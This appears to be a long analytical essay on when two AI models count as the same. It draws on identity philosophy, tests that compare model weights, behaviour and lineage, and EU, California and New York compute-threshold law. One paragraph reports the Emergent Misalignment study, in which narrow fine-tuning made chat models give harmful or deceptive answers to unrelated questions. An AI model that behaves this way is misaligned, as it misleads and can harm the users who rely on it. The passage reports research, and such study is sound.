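Philosophers know this problem from the Ship of Theseus. Plutarch reports that people disputed whether a ship remained the same after its owners replaced its planks. Thomas Hobbes imagined somebody collecting the old planks and building a second ship from them. The repaired ship and the reassembled ship both have a good claim to be the original, but they are clearly two ships. Some philosophers, including Wiggins, prefer the repaired one because it has a more continuous path through space and time.

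That solution does not transfer well to software. A plank can be in only one ship at a time, but a developer can copy M's weights to any number of machines and leave the original file untouched. No one thinks M becomes a different model when someone copies it to a server in another country, even though the copy's path has a gap.

Under another proposal, the best candidate is M. If M-chat is M's only descendant and M itself no longer exists, M-chat is M, but if there are two equally good candidates, neither is. Robert Nozick worked out a version that avoids the main logical objections. It would still make bad law, because whether M-chat's developer had a new model to register could depend on whether another firm had built M-code or anybody had kept a backup of M.

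Derek Parfit considered imaginary cases in which one person splits into two and concluded that identity is not what matters. The owner of the original ship could be entitled to both later ships even if neither is strictly the original. Lawmakers could likewise attach some duties to descent instead of identity. M's developer might have to pass on safety information to the makers of M-chat and M-code, without anyone needing to decide whether either model is M.

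Merging causes trouble even for that approach. Suppose M-merge combines M with N, an unrelated model. M-merge cannot be identical to both, since M and N were never one model. If a register instead groups models into families by shared pre-training run, the families will overlap. M shares a run with M-merge, and M-merge shares one with N, but M and N share none, so sharing a run is not transitive once models can be merged. The register can record both M and N as parents of M-merge, but it can no longer put each model in exactly one family. With the adapter method of Chen and colleagues, N's contribution might be small, and someone would have to decide how large a contribution must be to count as parentage.

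### Evans's argument against indeterminate identity

So far it has seemed possible that some questions about sameness have no answer. Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, a paper one page long, argues that identity itself can never be indeterminate in this way. With M and M-code as the example, the argument goes:

1. Assume that it is indeterminate whether M is M-code.
2. Then M-code has a certain property: it is indeterminate whether it is M.
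3. It is not indeterminate whether M is M.
4. So M lacks that property.
5. M-code has a property that M lacks. By Leibniz's Law, M is not M-code.

The argument assumes that it is indeterminate whether M is M-code and concludes that M is not M-code. This is not quite a contradiction, because the conclusion does not say that the matter is determinate. Evans gets a contradiction by putting "definitely" in front of every step, so that the conclusion becomes "definitely, M is not M-code". For this he needs a strong logic of "definitely", in which it is never unclear whether something is unclear. Anyone who believes in higher-order vagueness has reason to reject that logic. Barz (2016), in *A Note on a Remark of Evans*, considers a different modification more promising.

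Critics also question step 2, which turns a statement about indeterminacy into a property of an object. Such moves can fail with other expressions. "Londres" is the French name for London, but in a philosophical example, Pierre believes that London and Londres are different cities. He does not believe that London is different from itself. By similar reasoning, Londres would have a property that London lacks, namely that Pierre thinks it different from London, and we would wrongly conclude that they are two cities. Heck finds the logic behind Evans's proof natural for vagueness but denies that it rules out vague objects.

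David Lewis thought that most readers had misunderstood Evans's argument. According to the University of Manchester's notes on his letters, he took it to support the view that vagueness lies in language. He read Evans as attacking the idea that the world contains objects with fuzzy boundaries. On this reading, names can still be vague. Lewis's example is the Australian outback. There are many regions with slightly different borders, and *On the Semantic Indecision of Vague Singular Terms* (López de Sa, 2007) quotes his remark that "nobody has been fool enough to try to enforce a choice" of one as the meaning of the word.

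If names are vague, step 2 fails. Suppose people have never decided whether "M" and "M-code" name sets of weights or lines of descent. "M is M-code" is false if the names stand for sets of weights, since the two sets differ, and true if they stand for lines of descent, since both go back to one pre-training run. The statement therefore has no definite truth value, but no object has the property of being indeterminately identical with something.

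"Same model" is therefore less mysterious than it first seemed. Any two specified sets of weights are either the same or different, so the only open question is what people mean by "M", which they can settle by choosing a meaning. But a legislator who chooses "line of descent" still hasn't said exactly where a line ends. On Lewis's view, there would be many candidate lines, some ending after moderate retraining and others continuing through almost anything, just as there are many candidates for the outback. The statute would still need to stipulate a boundary.

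### Identity by function

The philosophers Massimiliano Carrara and Pieter Vermaas took a different approach in 2009, proposing that an artefact's kind depends on its "techno-function", or what its designers made it to do. An aeroplane's techno-function is to fly. To decide whether two artefacts of a kind are the same, Carrara and Vermaas also consider how the parts work together to perform the function and which arrangement of parts designers treat as normal. If all three match, the artefacts count as the same even if their materials differ.

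Ferrario adapts the account to AI systems. In place of the working principle and normal arrangement he puts two measures of trustworthiness. A system's trustworthiness profile is the list of requirements it has to meet to count as working properly in its intended use, such as accuracy, fairness and the ability to explain its outputs. A document for each requirement states how far the system will meet it. The trustworthiness level combines the system's performance on all of them into a single measure, which can change over time. His tests are:

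- **Over time:** a system at one time is the same system at a later time if it has kept the same techno-function, profile and level.
- **At one time:** two systems are the same if they have the same techno-function, profile and level at that time.

Ferrario argues that the EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification already contains most of the first test, because a change of purpose, or an unplanned change that affects compliance, produces a new system. The Act has no precise counterpart to his level.

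In the hospital case, the triage system seems to have ceased to exist under his first test, because the new fairness constraints and extended explanations alter its profile, unless the provider had planned for them in its original documents. Ferrario adds that the overnight retraining probably reflects a fall in the level. This fits poorly with his description of the case, in which accuracy remained stable. A review of patients' charts is better evidence of decline. Clinicians found that the explanations had become empty and useless for talking to families, a change that a level computed mainly from accuracy would not have reflected.

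Under Ferrario's test, whether the two face-recognition systems are the same depends on whether the profile includes speed. If it does, system A's higher score for operational performance gives it a different level from B, so they are two systems. If the profile covers only accuracy, robustness and the other properties that the conformity procedures tested identically, A and B are probably the same. The test identifies the source of the disagreement but won't end it, because the vendor wants speed in the profile and the airport authorities do not.

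The second test also counts some clearly separate systems as one. If two rival vendors independently built triage systems with the same function, profile and level, the test would count them as the same system. One vendor could withdraw its system while the other kept selling its own, so by Leibniz's Law the two are not identical. Ferrario has defined a form of similarity, though a transitive one, because any two systems that match a third in function, profile and level also match each other. His stated purpose is to help officials decide whether evidence about one system applies to another, and similarity may be enough for that. But officials must measure both systems to know that their levels match, so the test saves less testing than it seems to. A match also doesn't show that a defect in one system is present in the other, since the two may share no weights or code.

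#### Vagueness and drift in the trustworthiness tests

"The same profile" is a precise test only if the profile is worded precisely. If the profile includes the requirement "the system treats age groups fairly", people can disagree about whether a new constraint changes that requirement or only implements it. Techno-functions have a similar weakness, because people can describe them at different levels of detail. M-chat's function might be "generating text from prompts", which it shares with almost every chatbot, or "answering customers' questions about insurance". Ferrario acknowledges much of this, noting that the intended uses of generative systems are vague, that his documents have no standard template, and that providers might exploit loose wording to avoid reassessment.

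"The same level", by contrast, is too strict if taken literally. A slight fall in accuracy that nothing else offsets would end the system, as would a slight improvement. A system could also stop existing and then return. If the level drops on Tuesday and recovers on Wednesday, Wednesday's system is the same as Monday's but different from Tuesday's.

To fix this, Ferrario divides levels into plateaus, for example high, medium and low. Small movements within a plateau leave the system the same, and crossing a boundary is a reason to consider reassessment. This deals with ordinary drift and, unlike a simple limit on the size of each change, keeps the relation transitive. But the boundaries also produce arbitrary results. Suppose accuracy alone determined the level and the top plateau began at 90%. A system that fell from 99% to 90% would remain the same system, while one that fell from 90% to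 89.9% would become a different one. A system whose accuracy hovered around 90% could still cease to exist and come back into existence several times a month.

Someone also has to set the boundaries and decide how to weight each requirement. Ferrario suggests using statistical methods to learn the plateaus from data, but accepts that the weights depend on the designer and the setting. He asks providers to declare and justify their choices in a standard format so that auditors can compare them.

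Combining requirements into one score can hide a change that a user cares about. Ferrario considers it an advantage that a temporary decline in one respect need not matter if the others remain high, as with star ratings for car safety. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B was more cautious than the original with both harmful and harmless requests. On a scale that valued caution and helpfulness equally, the copy's gain in caution might cancel out its loss in helpfulness and leave its score the same as the original's, but a clinic that relied on the model to answer harmless questions about medicines would notice the difference.

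## Ways to decide whether two models are the same

Ferrario's tests require someone to design a profile and a score for each use. Engineers and officials usually rely on simpler criteria. They ask whether two models have identical weights, behave alike, share an ancestor, differ by only a small modification, or carry the same name. Researchers have built tests for some of these five criteria and measured how often the tests are wrong. But the criteria give different answers even for ordinary releases such as M-4bit.

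### Identical weights

An engineer can check whether two files of weights match by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Identical files always produce the same string, and the chance that two different files will do so is negligible. If a developer publishes the hash of M-chat, anyone with a copy can check it in minutes, without having to decide how similar two models must be to count as the same. A rule would still have to specify the file, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash.

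A mismatch between two model files shows that they differ but not whether the difference matters. Each layer of a network contains many hidden units, which carry out intermediate calculations. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that anyone can reorder these units, along with the weights leading into and out of them, without changing the model's output. Even a layer with only ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orders. Each order gives a different file, but mathematically all the files compute the same function.

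A tiny edit can also ruin a model. Earlier research found "super weights", individual weights whose removal makes some models worse by orders of magnitude. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the known super weights of OLMo-1B, a small open model, to zero. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell from about 61% to 27%, barely better than guessing. Removing the largest weights from five other models had no measurable effect. So the effect of changing one weight in M-chat depends on which weight it is, and a changed hash doesn't show whether the edit was harmless or ruined the model.

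In the reverse case, the settings change but the weights do not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received a version with a modified system prompt. Grok's maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Changing a system prompt does not change the hash of the weights. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the distinction between a model and the system around it affected who was liable. A court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It found them at fault, rather than the underlying model, because other parts of their system had brought out the behaviour.

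Most users of commercial models can't compute a hash because they never see the weights. They reach the model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. A provider can help by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can attest which code and weights it is running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this slowed an 8-billion-parameter model. The sealed version produced about 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and 15% less with a single request. Providers have to choose to offer this, and users must trust the maker of the chip.

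### Same behaviour

A user who has only API access can still compare two models' replies. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so one model may answer the same question differently each time, and a single mismatch doesn't show that the models differ. The user has to compare how often each model gives each possible reply.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard problem in statistics. They assumed that the user can collect replies from a trusted reference, such as the weights that Meta publishes for its Llama models, as well as from the API. In their main experiments the prompts were 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. They drew an average of ten replies per prompt from each side, with a maximum of 50 tokens. To compare two replies to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token.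 Leaving out a scaling factor, their measure is:

distance = average agreement within the reference sample + average agreement within the API sample − 2 × average agreement between the two samples.

Suppose two reference replies agree at 10 positions on average, and so do two API replies, but a reference reply and an API reply agree at only 8. The distance is 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4.

To see whether chance alone could produce a distance of 4, the user can pool the replies, split them randomly into two groups and recompute the distance, repeating this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of these splits that give a distance of at least 4. If it falls below a significance level chosen beforehand, often 0.05, the user concludes that the distributions differ. At a level of 0.05, the test wrongly flags an API that serves the claimed model at most 5% of the time. The test's power is the chance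 that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues found a median power of 77.4% against quantised or watermarked copies (watermarking adjusts a model so that its text is recognisable later). The test also detected fine-tuned copies more than half the time after only 42 training steps.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tests whether an API's outputs match those of a model's published weights. In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one Llama model from one provider. At the 1% significance level used, chance alone would be expected to flag fewer than one. One provider's Llama-3 8B differed in its outputs from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different company, did.

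### Why a test can show difference but not identity

An endpoint that passes such a test may still be serving a different model. At 77.4% power, the test misses a real difference in more than a fifth of cases. Cai and colleagues found much lower power, always below 20% and often close to 5%, when they used the test to tell smaller models from their quantised copies. A test with 5% power and a 5% significance level flags a changed model no more often than an unchanged one, so a pass is no evidence that the model is the same. More samples raise the power, so the result depends partly on how many samples the tester can afford.

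More samples would not help if the measure can't detect the difference. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no", each half the time, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", each half the time. Two replies from the same model agree at both positions or at neither, so they agree at one position on average. Two replies from different models always agree at exactly one position. The distance is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, even though the models never give the same reply. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a distance of zero does not imply equality. Other measures can in principle detect any difference, but they need many more samples. They also cover only the prompts in the test, so two models could match on Wikipedia extracts and differ on medical questions.

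Statisticians can instead test whether the difference between two models is smaller than a stated margin. A pass supports the claim that the models are close enough, but somebody has to choose the margin and the prompts. Closeness within a margin is also not transitive, as in the example of the 100 programming problems.

A rule that counted any detectable difference as a new model would be far too strict. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to a model and recorded the log probabilities of its first output token, which show how likely the model was to produce each option. They compared 290 variants of five small models with the originals and could detect a single step of fine-tuning. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection, their method scored 0.915 and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670. The sorites about training steps relied on a step too small for anyone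 to notice in use. A tester can sometimes measure such a step, but this does not make it important. If detectability were the criterion, M could become a new model after almost every step, and more often as testers' instruments improved.

Differences also appear when nobody has changed the model. The log probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned for the letter "x" fluctuated over two weeks, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to hardware and other users' requests. They had to test whether the averages had moved, because the individual values never stay fixed. Cai and colleagues ran 100 queries on two open models hosted by various API services, asking for the most likely token at every step, and the outputs never exactly matched those of local copies.

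According to *API-TAIL* (2026), honest providers change the distribution of a model's replies, often without documenting it, by setting the temperature (how random the choice of words is), repetition penalties and default system prompts. The paper's test therefore compares an API with a range of legitimate configurations and looks for individual replies that would be odd under all of them. This is fairer to honest providers, but the cut-off now depends on which configurations someone decides are legitimate.

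A tester's access also limits what they can detect. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses only the first token of each reply, without log probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method that needs a local copy of the genuine model, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model, whose weights aren't available. As *DiFR* (2025) explains, the tester draws one reply from the API and typically 100 from the local copy, then checks where the API's reply ranks among them. If the models match, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

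### Shared lineage

M-chat and M-code behave differently, but both descend from M. The developer's training records are the obvious evidence for this, and if they are missing or disputed, the weights often contain evidence too. Training starts from random numbers, and the hidden units have an arbitrary order that further training doesn't change. After fine-tuning, the seventeenth unit of a layer will usually still resemble the seventeenth unit of the parent more than any other, whereas in two networks that started separately, it could resemble any unit.

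Zhu and colleagues built tests on this fact. They pair each hidden unit in one network with its closest counterpart in the other and check whether the pairing preserves the original order. They tried this on 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related by descent, and all 69 gave p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The models included Llemma, a mathematics model separated from Llama 2 by another 750 billion tokens of training, 37.5% of the amount used for Llama 2 itself.

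Anyone can defeat the simplest version of this test by shuffling a model's hidden units. But these networks have layers with two groups of weights that apparently must be shuffled in the same way to keep the output unchanged. A second test therefore pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, once using each group, and checks whether the pairings agree. It still worked when Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of the 32 main blocks of weights in a Llama 2 descendant with a newly trained substitute.

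Under these tests, two models are independent if they began from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs, so M-mini would be independent of M-chat. A model can also inherit only part of another. Meta started the smaller Llama 3.2-3B from cut-down layers of Llama 3.1-8B, and the second test identified which layers it had used. The first test found parts of Mistral-7B in a model with a different architecture. A rule based on descent would need to specify how much a model must inherit to count as a descendant.

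If the weights are secret, a tester has to infer descent from the model's behaviour. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send random prompts to a model and its suspected parent and record how often the first tokens of their replies match. They then test whether the model agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of a set of unrelated "control" models. They argue that no fixed percentage of matches proves descent, because the figure varies with the amount of fine-tuning. In trials on two collections totalling over 600 models, with 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the relationships that existed, and 90–95% of those it reported were genuine.

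On the larger collection, using 2,000 prompts instead of 500 raised the share of real relationships found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of reports that were correct from 95% to 92%. Nikolić and colleagues explain that a more sensitive test also finds models that are alike for other reasons, such as similar training data. The choice of controls matters much more than the number of prompts. With four controls picked at random from that collection, fewer than 10% of the reports were correct.

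Zhu and colleagues likewise found that similarity in behaviour is a poor guide to descent. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of the first Llama, which Meta had trained independently. Descent is harder to infer when a model has several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that returns a set of candidate ancestors and aims to include every true one with a chosen level of confidence. For M-merge, the set should include both M and the unrelated parent, but it would not show which of them M-merge "is".

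### Size of the modification

One can also measure how much work it took to turn one model into the other, rather than compare the finished models. The European Commission's one-third guideline does this with training compute. Other possible measures are the number of further training examples, the share of weights that changed and the total distance they moved. Each measure needs a cut-off, and they don't always rank modifications in the same order. In Subramanian and colleagues' experiments with OLMo-1B, an adapter trained with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, was only 0.16% of the model's size but raised accuracy on the science questions from 61% to 67%. Shuffling the hidden units moves a large share of the weights but doesn't change the answers.

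A developer can achieve a lot with comparatively little extra training. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training the base version of an earlier model, V3, mainly with reinforcement learning. Its 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature* put the cost of this stage at about $294,000, roughly 5% of the $5.6 million or so it had earlier reported for V3. Both figures leave out the cost of research and failed attempts. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported a score of 39.2% for V3's chat version and 79.8% for R1. If cost is a fair guide to compute, the change from V3 to R1 would be far too small to count under a one-third rule.

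A small modification can also affect behaviour beyond its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on a narrow set of programming examples with undisclosed security flaws. The models sometimes gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, though the effect varied between models. A provider therefore can't assume that a narrow update will leave the rest of a model's behaviour unchanged, and the amount of training would not have predicted the change in this case.

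Two modifications of the same size can have opposite effects. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 of OLMo-1B's largest weights, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to 26%. When they instead trained 4,096 weights chosen at random from the type of layer that holds most of the largest weights, accuracy rose to 64%. Any cut-off based on the number of weights changed would treat these two modifications alike.

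Opposite cases, in which extensive further training changed a model little, are harder to find, perhaps because developers have no reason to release a model that more training failed to improve. Other kinds of large edits with small effects are easy to find. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed 30–50% of a model's weights before its performance collapsed. Quantisation alters almost every weight, but Cai and colleagues found that 8-bit copies usually scored close to the originals. Llama-3-70B answered 78.2% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and its 8-bit copy answered 77.8%. The smaller Llama-3-8B lost more on one set of mathematics problems, falling from 20.4% to 15.2%, so the same operation can barely affect one model and noticeably weaken another.

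Measures of size are still useful for rules about who spent how much compute, and a developer can calculate the ratio before training begins. But R1 and the narrow fine-tuning results are strong evidence against using size as a stand-in for changes in abilities or risks.

### Name or version number

The last criterion compares labels. It is the easiest to apply and can be perfectly precise, since two names either match or do not. However, the developer decides where one version ends, for technical or commercial reasons, and that decision need not follow changes in the weights. Anthropic has used two names for one set of weights, and Cursor has used one name for a stream of checkpoints.

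A shared name also does not prove that two endpoints serve the same model, because a provider can run a different model from the one it names. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a test that compared their replies with "fingerprints", the characteristic patterns of known models. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but the version sold by each reseller answered only about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues note that a fingerprint matching another model suggests substitution but does not prove it, and that an endpoint that passes today may serve a different model tomorrow.

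Asking a model to identify itself does not help much. In Cai and colleagues' tests, models could usually name their family and developer but gave reliable details of their size or quantisation less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama often made it say so.

Even reputable providers may change what they run under the same model name. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they estimated between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. Their method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so some of these changes may not have altered the model itself.

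### The criteria applied to the M family

To apply all five criteria to the invented releases, we assume that M-chat took 5% of M's compute and M-code took three times as much as M. We also assume that the maker of M-merge started from M and used an adapter to add skills from the unrelated model, with little further training. For the behaviour column, we assume a sensitive test with plenty of samples. In the size column, a model counts as different if the extra training exceeded a third of the original compute. In the last two rows, the developer alters M-chat and keeps the name.

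| Pair | Weights | Behaviour | Lineage | Size | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and M-chat | Different | Different | Same | Same | Different |
| M-chat and M-4bit | Different | Probably different | Same | Same | Different |
| M and M-code | Different | Different | Same | Different | Different |
| M-chat and M-mini | Different | Different, though scores may be close | Different | No clear answer | Different |
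| M and M-merge | Different | Different | Partly the same | Same | Different |
| M-chat and M-agent | Same | Different | Same | Same | Different |
| M-chat before and after one weight changes | Different | Depends on the weight | Same | Same | Same |
| M-chat before and after a new system prompt | Same | Probably different | Same | Same | Same |

No pair gets the same answer from all five criteria. M-mini and M-chat come closest, but the size criterion doesn't fit them because training M-mini modified none of M-chat's weights. Training a small student network might take only 2% as much compute as training its teacher. An official who simply compared the two amounts would then count M-mini as the same model as M-chat under the one-third rule, although they share no weights.

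The row for one changed weight is the hardest to handle by combining criteria. A rule might count two versions as the same if they match in lineage, size and name. M-chat would still match on all three after the change, even if the changed weight was critical and the network could no longer write a coherent sentence. Requiring identical weights as well would make the altered version count as different, but it would also exclude every version with a harmless change.

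A more workable arrangement would use a hash mismatch to trigger testing. If the hashes of the weights and of the settings around them both match, the files need no further comparison. If either differs, someone tests the behaviour relevant to the rule. This would catch the ruined copy of M-chat and the new system prompt, and a harmless reordering of hidden units would require only a retest. But the tester would still need to know how large a difference in behaviour the rule allows. Statistical theory can be used to calculate how many samples are needed to detect a difference of a given size, but that size has to come from the purpose of the rule.

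## Which training compute belongs to which model

A rule that sets a compute threshold needs a test of sameness only to decide which calculations to add together. Ambiguity, vagueness, measurement error and gaps in the rule can all make this difficult, and each needs a different remedy. Measurement error means that the total is a definite number but nobody knows it exactly. A gap means that the rule provides no answer or makes nobody responsible.

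### The thresholds

The EU's lower threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can, among other things, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no practical test for this. The Commission therefore looks for training compute above 10²³ FLOP and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. It calls this an "indicative criterion" and allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. An April 2025 draft proposed 10²² FLOP (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its reference examples, small models trained by non-commercial groups for research, were unrepresentative.

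The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm that the Act calls systemic. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but has to supply the evidence. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for doing this with ESM3, which was trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold therefore determines who has to notify the Commission and who bears the burden of proof, but does not by itself determine which models belong in the class.

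The American thresholds are ten times higher. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a broadly capable model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first version of the Act required both 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

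### What California and New York count

The California Legislature's total includes the computation for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material" change that the developer later makes to an existing model. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same clause. A developer that trains M and then turns it into M-chat must add the two amounts and cannot restart the count by renaming a checkpoint. "Material" is vague, but this matters little when amounts are added, because a modification small enough to be doubtful will rarely change the total by much.

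The wording works less well when a second firm continues training the model. Suppose firm A trains a model with 9×10²⁵ operations and firm B adds 2×10²⁵, for a total of 1.1×10²⁶. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count as cumulative, so B's version looks like a frontier model. But the main duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the legislature defined as a person who has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power on the model as would meet the technical specification, and B used only a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

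Perhaps B counts as a frontier developer only if it performs 10²⁶ operations itself, or perhaps it qualifies because the specification includes the original run, whoever paid for it. On the stricter reading, there would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, since A's own model stays below the threshold. The legislature could remove the ambiguity with a few words about whose compute counts, but choosing the stricter reading would leave this gap in the law.

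Neither statute's definition mentions distillation. Since making M-mini does not modify M-chat, the compute behind M-chat apparently does not count towards M-mini. New York's lawmakers had considered this case. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that the 2025 text also covered a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. The amended definition drops this clause, so a small model distilled from a frontier model now falls outside the Act unless its own training passes 10²⁶ operations. This leaves a gap, but the earlier clause would have required officials to decide how close a model's capabilities must be to count as "similar".

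### Everything the original provider does

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025. At the start of May 2026, the download page still offered that version and listed no revision. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

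In the guidelines, the European Commission concedes that providers develop models through an "iterative and interlinked process". It writes that techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle". It therefore interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which the Commission describes as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds general capabilities. Anything the provider does to the model after that, or hires someone else to do, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

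If M's developer made M-chat and M-4bit, both therefore count as the same model as M. DeepSeek's R1 is likewise the same model as the V3 base it came from, even though R1 is far better at mathematics. In the April draft, as Orrick notes, a provider's own modifications could create a new model, but under the final text they never do.

The broad reading suits a compute threshold because renaming a model does not exempt its developer. If M starts at 9×10²⁴ FLOP and its developer's further training takes the total past 10²⁵, the developer must notify. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before pre-training starts, since they have to plan and reserve the computing power anyway, and to keep monitoring it for as long as the model is in use. It also expects them to keep their documentation and, for the most powerful models, their risk assessment up to date throughout that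 time. These duties would fit badly with a reading that treated each update as a new model.

One legal objection is that the Act's explanatory text does not clearly support the rule. Recital 97 says that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", with no exception for the original developer. The Commission relies on this passage only when it discusses other firms, and the Court of Justice could disagree with the Commission.

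Branching is also a problem for the lifecycle rule. Suppose M's developer makes a chat version and a coding version, each with 6×10²³ FLOP of extra training. Each version then has 9.6×10²⁴ FLOP behind it, which is below the threshold. But if both are the same model, as the lifecycle rule implies, one could add both branches to M's compute and get 1.02×10²⁵, which is above it. The Commission's general principle is to count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Training the coding version contributed nothing to the chat version, so under that principle it makes more sense to keep two separate totals. The difficulty arises because "model" can mean either a line of descent or a set of weights. The Commission uses descent to decide what the model is, but its counting principle makes better sense if a model is a set of weights.

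"Large pre-training run" is vague as well. Years later, a developer might train M again on as much new text as the first time. This second run would belong to M because it came after the original run, but it would also be a large run that builds general capabilities, which is how the Commission describes the beginning of a model. The compute total barely depends on whether the run counts as part of M or as the start of a new model, because the Commission also counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer starts from.

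### When another firm becomes a provider

A downstream modifier is someone who changes a model but is not its original provider and does not act on that provider's behalf. According to the European Commission, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

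The test is therefore vague, and the number serves as evidence that a modification meets it. The European Commission's published FAQ is more categorical, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A firm that relied on the FAQ alone would think the rule was sharp. Under the guidelines, a modifier at 20% might still become a provider if the change in capabilities were large enough, as the step from V3 to R1 arguably was. The guidelines do not specify how large the change must be.

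The European Commission chose this approach partly because it does not want every small adjustment to a model to trigger a provider's duties. It also cites the EU's general guide to product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. When a modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission expects it to involve a significant amount of new training data and to change the model in ways that matter to authorities and to firms building on it. If the original model already posed systemic risk, the Commission thinks its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would alter that risk.

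It chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount so that small and large models would get equal treatment. The reasoning depends on a standard approximation for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

If a modifier trains all of a model's weights on new text, the number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio of new to original compute equals the ratio of new to original tokens. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives about 7.5×10²² FLOP. A modifier would pass a third of that after 1.1 trillion tokens, and the same would be true for a model a hundred times larger trained on the same amount of text. The equivalence is only rough for other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, where much of the compute goes to generating the model's answers.

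When the modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it isn't. A third of M's actual compute is 3×10²⁴ FLOP, but the substitute is about 3.3×10²², some ninety times lower. If M's developer keeps the compute figure secret, someone who fine-tunes M with a modest amount of compute could therefore become a provider, unless they can estimate the figure from M's parameter and token counts.

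The new provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the full set of duties for such models.

#### Is the modified model a new model?

Lawyers disagree about whether passing the one-third mark creates a new model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the rule as a test for when a model has changed enough to become a new one. Clifford Chance (2025) observes that the Commission seems to avoid expressly calling the modified model new.

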